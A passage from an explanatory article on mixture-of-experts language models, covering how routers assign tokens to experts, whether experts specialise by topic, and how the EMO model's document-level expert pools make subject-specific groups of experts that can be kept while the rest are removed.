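| 3 | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.03 |

If each token uses two experts, this token goes to experts 1 and 2. The layer adds 0.64 times the output of expert 1 and 0.24 times the output of expert 2 to the residual stream. If the next token's hidden state is (−1, 2), the scores are −1, 2, −5 and 3, so that token goes to experts 4 and 2. Neighbouring words can therefore use different experts.

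Without any correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others poorly trained. Engineers usually prevent this with a load-balancing penalty:

penalty = n × Σ_i f_i P_i

where n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives and P_i is its average probability. If each token goes to one expert, the penalty is 1 when all the experts are used equally and n when a single expert receives every token with certainty.

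### Topics in ordinary mixtures of experts

Early reports disagreed about whether experts specialise in topics. The 2024 paper on Mixtral, a Mistral AI model, found no "obvious patterns" in how experts were assigned by topic, as quoted in *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026). The developers of OLMoE, an open model released later that year, reported clearer differences between domains. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) suggests that Mixtral was unusual because of "sparse upcycling", in which the experts start as copies of an ordinary model's feed-forward layer.

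Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain routing by the geometry of hidden states. A router only multiplies and adds, so two tokens with nearly identical hidden states must get nearly identical scores. Tokens with different hidden states can still share experts, as in the example above, where (2, 1) and (6, 5) both lead to experts 1 and 2. They confirmed this pattern in five models. They also compared 100 passages of general web text with 100 passages of mathematical web text. Passages from different collections had less similar hidden states, and passages with less similar hidden states tended to use less similar sets of experts.

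Some routing by domain is therefore almost inevitable, since hidden states differ between domains, but this doesn't imply that each expert serves a single domain. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 60 models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the tokens. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of these experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. The way a solution is written seems to affect routing at least as much as the problem does. Every problem was mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show whether mathematics and law use the same experts.

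Routing can also change between reading a prompt and answering it. The later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Once the model began to answer the exam question, its choice of experts moved away from those used for the Wimbledon passage. A study that records routing only on prompts could miss this difference.

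To study what individual experts respond to, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when a token would go to a given expert. They then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had one narrow subject, its features should all fall into one cluster. An expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. One expert responded to both instructions in the C programming language and names of spices and herbs.

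They conclude that an expert handles many unrelated subjects, much as a polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated features. The result supports this, but requiring a topic-specialised expert to keep to one cluster is a strict standard. A biology expert could reasonably respond to cells, diseases and ecosystems, which might fall into three of the 50 clusters. The experts were also more coherent than chance, so the evidence against narrow specialists is stronger than the evidence against weak preferences for a broad subject.

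Experts can also be more active on one domain without being dedicated to it. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which some experts responded mainly to particular languages, and work in which a model kept most of its coding ability after losing half its experts. They point out that an expert often active on Spanish can still have many other functions.

### Why experts can follow words instead of subjects

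*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens by their routing probabilities in a standard MoE. The groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, definite articles, proper names and forms of "to be", and a single document's tokens were scattered across many groups.

If a router chooses experts separately for each token, it makes sense for them to specialise in kinds of words rather than topics. After "the", a model usually has to predict a noun or an adjective, whether the text is about cells or contracts. An expert for articles is useful in every document, while a biology expert would have to learn the same grammar again. The router also has little information about the topic in early layers, where a hidden state mostly reflects the token itself. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" in an everyday context and a programming context, gpt-oss-20b sent it to largely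 the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

An expert's activity also seems to depend on context, not only on word identity. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict each expert's activity in gpt-oss-20b from a list of the 100 tokens it most often received. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.30, barely above the 0.26 from always predicting that the expert is active. Descriptions based on sparse-autoencoder features reached 0.49. The list is a crude test of word identity, however, because the most frequent tokens for any expert probably include many common words.

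Load balancing can work against topic specialisation too. If the penalty is computed over a single biology document, it pushes that document's tokens to spread evenly across all the experts. If it is computed over many documents on different subjects, biology tokens can go to some experts and law tokens to others while the overall load stays even.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MoE Routing Testbed* on data with known domains: Wikipedia in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Their small models had 32 experts and used four per token, so each of the eight languages could have four experts of its own. They measured specialisation by routing purity, which is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over all experts. An expert that receives 70% Thai tokens and 30% Hindi tokens has a purity of 0.7.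 When the penalty covered more texts at once, experts could specialise more without some going unused.

The researchers also built a reference router that sent language-specific tokens only to the experts for that language. The best version did this for only about half the tokens and allowed the rest, such as digits and punctuation, to go to any expert. Sending every token to its language's experts gave the worst predictions. Even when the domains are as different as Thai and German, much of the text seems to benefit from shared experts. The reference router also gave better predictions than every learned router they tried, so training may fail to find a useful separation even when one exists. However, subjects within English share far more vocabulary than these languages do.

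### EMO: one pool of experts per document

EMO, a model from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Allen Institute for AI, changes the routing rule to encourage topic specialisation. During training, the router must select experts for every token in a document from the same pool. The training uses no topic labels. It relies on the tokens in a document usually sharing a subject, so the model can learn to use similar pools for documents on similar subjects.

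For each document, the router works as follows:

1. Calculate the usual probabilities for every token and average them over the document.
2. Put the d experts with the highest averages into the document's pool.
3. Set the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescale the remaining ones so that they add up to 1.
4. Choose each token's experts from the pool.

Suppose there are four experts, the pool holds two, each token uses one, and a document has three tokens:

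| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. Token 3 would normally go to expert 4, but it has to use expert 2, whose rescaled probability is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. Training then adjusts expert 2 to handle that token in this kind of document.

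The pool size varies randomly between documents because models trained with one fixed size performed poorly at any other. The load-balancing penalty is calculated across many documents at once, which keeps it from conflicting with the shared pools.

EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses about one billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that is always active, and uses eight per token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on one trillion tokens from the OLMoE collection, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. For comparison, they trained a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same data.

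The researchers grouped tokens by EMO's routing, and another language model described the groups, with labels such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US politics & elections". These descriptions are somewhat subjective. The pool rule encourages tokens from one document to be grouped together, but it doesn't require different documents about health to use the same experts, so the grouping across documents is informative. The researchers also compared average expert use across 24 human-labelled categories of web page. Most pairs of categories had a cosine similarity above 0.6 in the standard model, but the similarities in EMO were below 0.4, especially in later layers.

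### Keeping a fraction of the experts

To test whether these groups can work alone, the researchers used a small set of examples to find the most relevant experts for each subject, such as biology, law or physics. They then deleted the rest and tested the model on new questions about that subject. EMO lost about one percentage point of accuracy on average with 25% of its experts, and about three with 12.5%. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points under the same cuts. On MMLU, where the full standard model scored 42.4%, a 15-point loss would leave it close to the 25% expected from guessing.

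The table shows EMO's MMLU scores alongside those of a standard model that followed the pool rule only in the final 50 billion tokens of training.

| Experts kept | EMO | Pool rule in the final phase only |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

Even brief training with the pool rule made the model noticeably more modular, although training with it from the start worked better. An ordinary model might already have some structure that the rule can strengthen, or it might learn the new structure quickly.

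The full EMO did slightly worse than the standard model on four of five groups of tests, although Wang, Bhagia and Min describe it as matching that model. It scored 63.1 against 63.9 on nine multiple-choice tests, 57.9 against 59.7 on five tests that require written answers, 18.5 against 19.3 on MMLU-Pro, and 12.0 against 13.9 on GSM8K. It did better only on MMLU, by 0.4 points. If these differences are more than noise, modularity slightly reduced performance.

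The cuts show that a small set of experts is enough for most of EMO's performance on a subject, but not that the set is specific to that subject. In principle, the same 32 experts could be good at answering multiple-choice questions about anything. The differences in routing between kinds of web page make this less likely, as does EMO's poorer performance on MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category, where small sets did worse than small models trained from scratch. A damage matrix would settle the matter, but the published experiments include neither of the two tests it needs. Researchers could give law questions to a model with only the biology experts, then remove those experts from the full model and test both subjects.

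### A penalty on connections between clusters

Golechha and colleagues tried to make networks modular by changing the training objective instead of the routing. They divided the neurons into clusters before training and rewarded the network for keeping its weights within them:

loss = prediction error − λ × C

where C is the clusterability score they used on ordinary networks, and λ sets the strength of the reward. In Pythia-70m, two passes through the training data raised C from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters, and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight.

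The clusters became almost separate in their weights but were no more specialised than those in ordinary networks, whether in models that classify photographs or in Gemma. However, networks trained without the penalty needed 61% more weights on average to recognise each class of photograph.

A likely reason is that the penalty depends only on the weights, not on which texts use them. Every token still passes through every cluster, so a language model can satisfy the penalty by having each cluster do a quarter of the computation on every text. The residual stream and the attention heads can then combine the results. EMO's rule affects which parts process a whole document, so it encourages different parts to handle different subjects.

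The paper is inconsistent about whether modularity reduces performance. Its conclusion states that overall performance did not decrease, but the modular Gemma did worse on chemistry questions than the ordinary one. A small transformer trained on a simple arithmetic task still solved it completely when its clusters were fully separate. Separation may therefore reduce performance little on a simple task and more in a language model, though these few cases are weak evidence of a general rule.

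These models also show that high clusterability is not enough to identify topic modules, since a model can score 0.97 even when its clusters have no recognisable subjects.

### Modular models as a check on detection methods

EMO and its standard counterpart share their architecture and data, so comparing them provides strong evidence. EMO passes the test of being cut to 25% of its experts, which shows that the test can detect groups of experts that are sufficient for a subject. The standard model fails the same test, which suggests that ordinary training did not produce such groups.

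Training with missing experts can't alone explain why EMO passes the test, because its performance fell quickly towards the level of guessing when the researchers kept random experts instead of relevant ones. Removing experts puts the standard model into a state it wasn't trained for, but it still did much worse than EMO after the researchers briefly retrained the reduced model on the subject, which should have helped it adjust.

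Even so, the result for the standard model rules out only modules made of small groups of experts. If one expert contains neurons for both biology and spices, biology could depend on a distinct set of neurons spread across most of the experts, and deleting 75% of the experts would destroy much of that set. A subject could also occupy its own subspace while using every expert. The result is even weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, which have no experts, router or load-balancing penalty.

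Detection methods for ordinary transformers need a similar check. Armstrong and colleagues tested neuron selection and ablation on three ordinary models but on no deliberately modular one. Their success with languages shows that the method can find specialised neurons when domains differ greatly, but not that it would find a biology module if one existed. Falke and colleagues provide a test with a known answer, but it is for measures of routing in MoE models. The networks with clustered weights are poor controls for topic modules because their clusters didn't specialise in topics.

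EMO and its standard counterpart, both publicly available, would make better controls. Researchers could ignore the routing, treat the neurons in all the experts as one set, and apply the usual methods to biology and law texts. For each subject, a good method should find neurons in EMO that lie mostly in the experts the router uses for that subject, and removing them should harm performance on that subject far more than on the other. The same method should find a much weaker pattern in the standard model. Researchers could test similarity maps in the same way. If the maps of both models had equally clear blocks for biology and law, the blocks would not be evidence of modules.

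This would be a fairly easy test, because the neurons in an unused expert are inactive. A harder test would use a transformer without experts, trained so that each document could use only some of its neurons. If a method found the resulting groups of neurons in that transformer but nothing similar in an ordinary one, the negative result for the ordinary transformer would be much more convincing.
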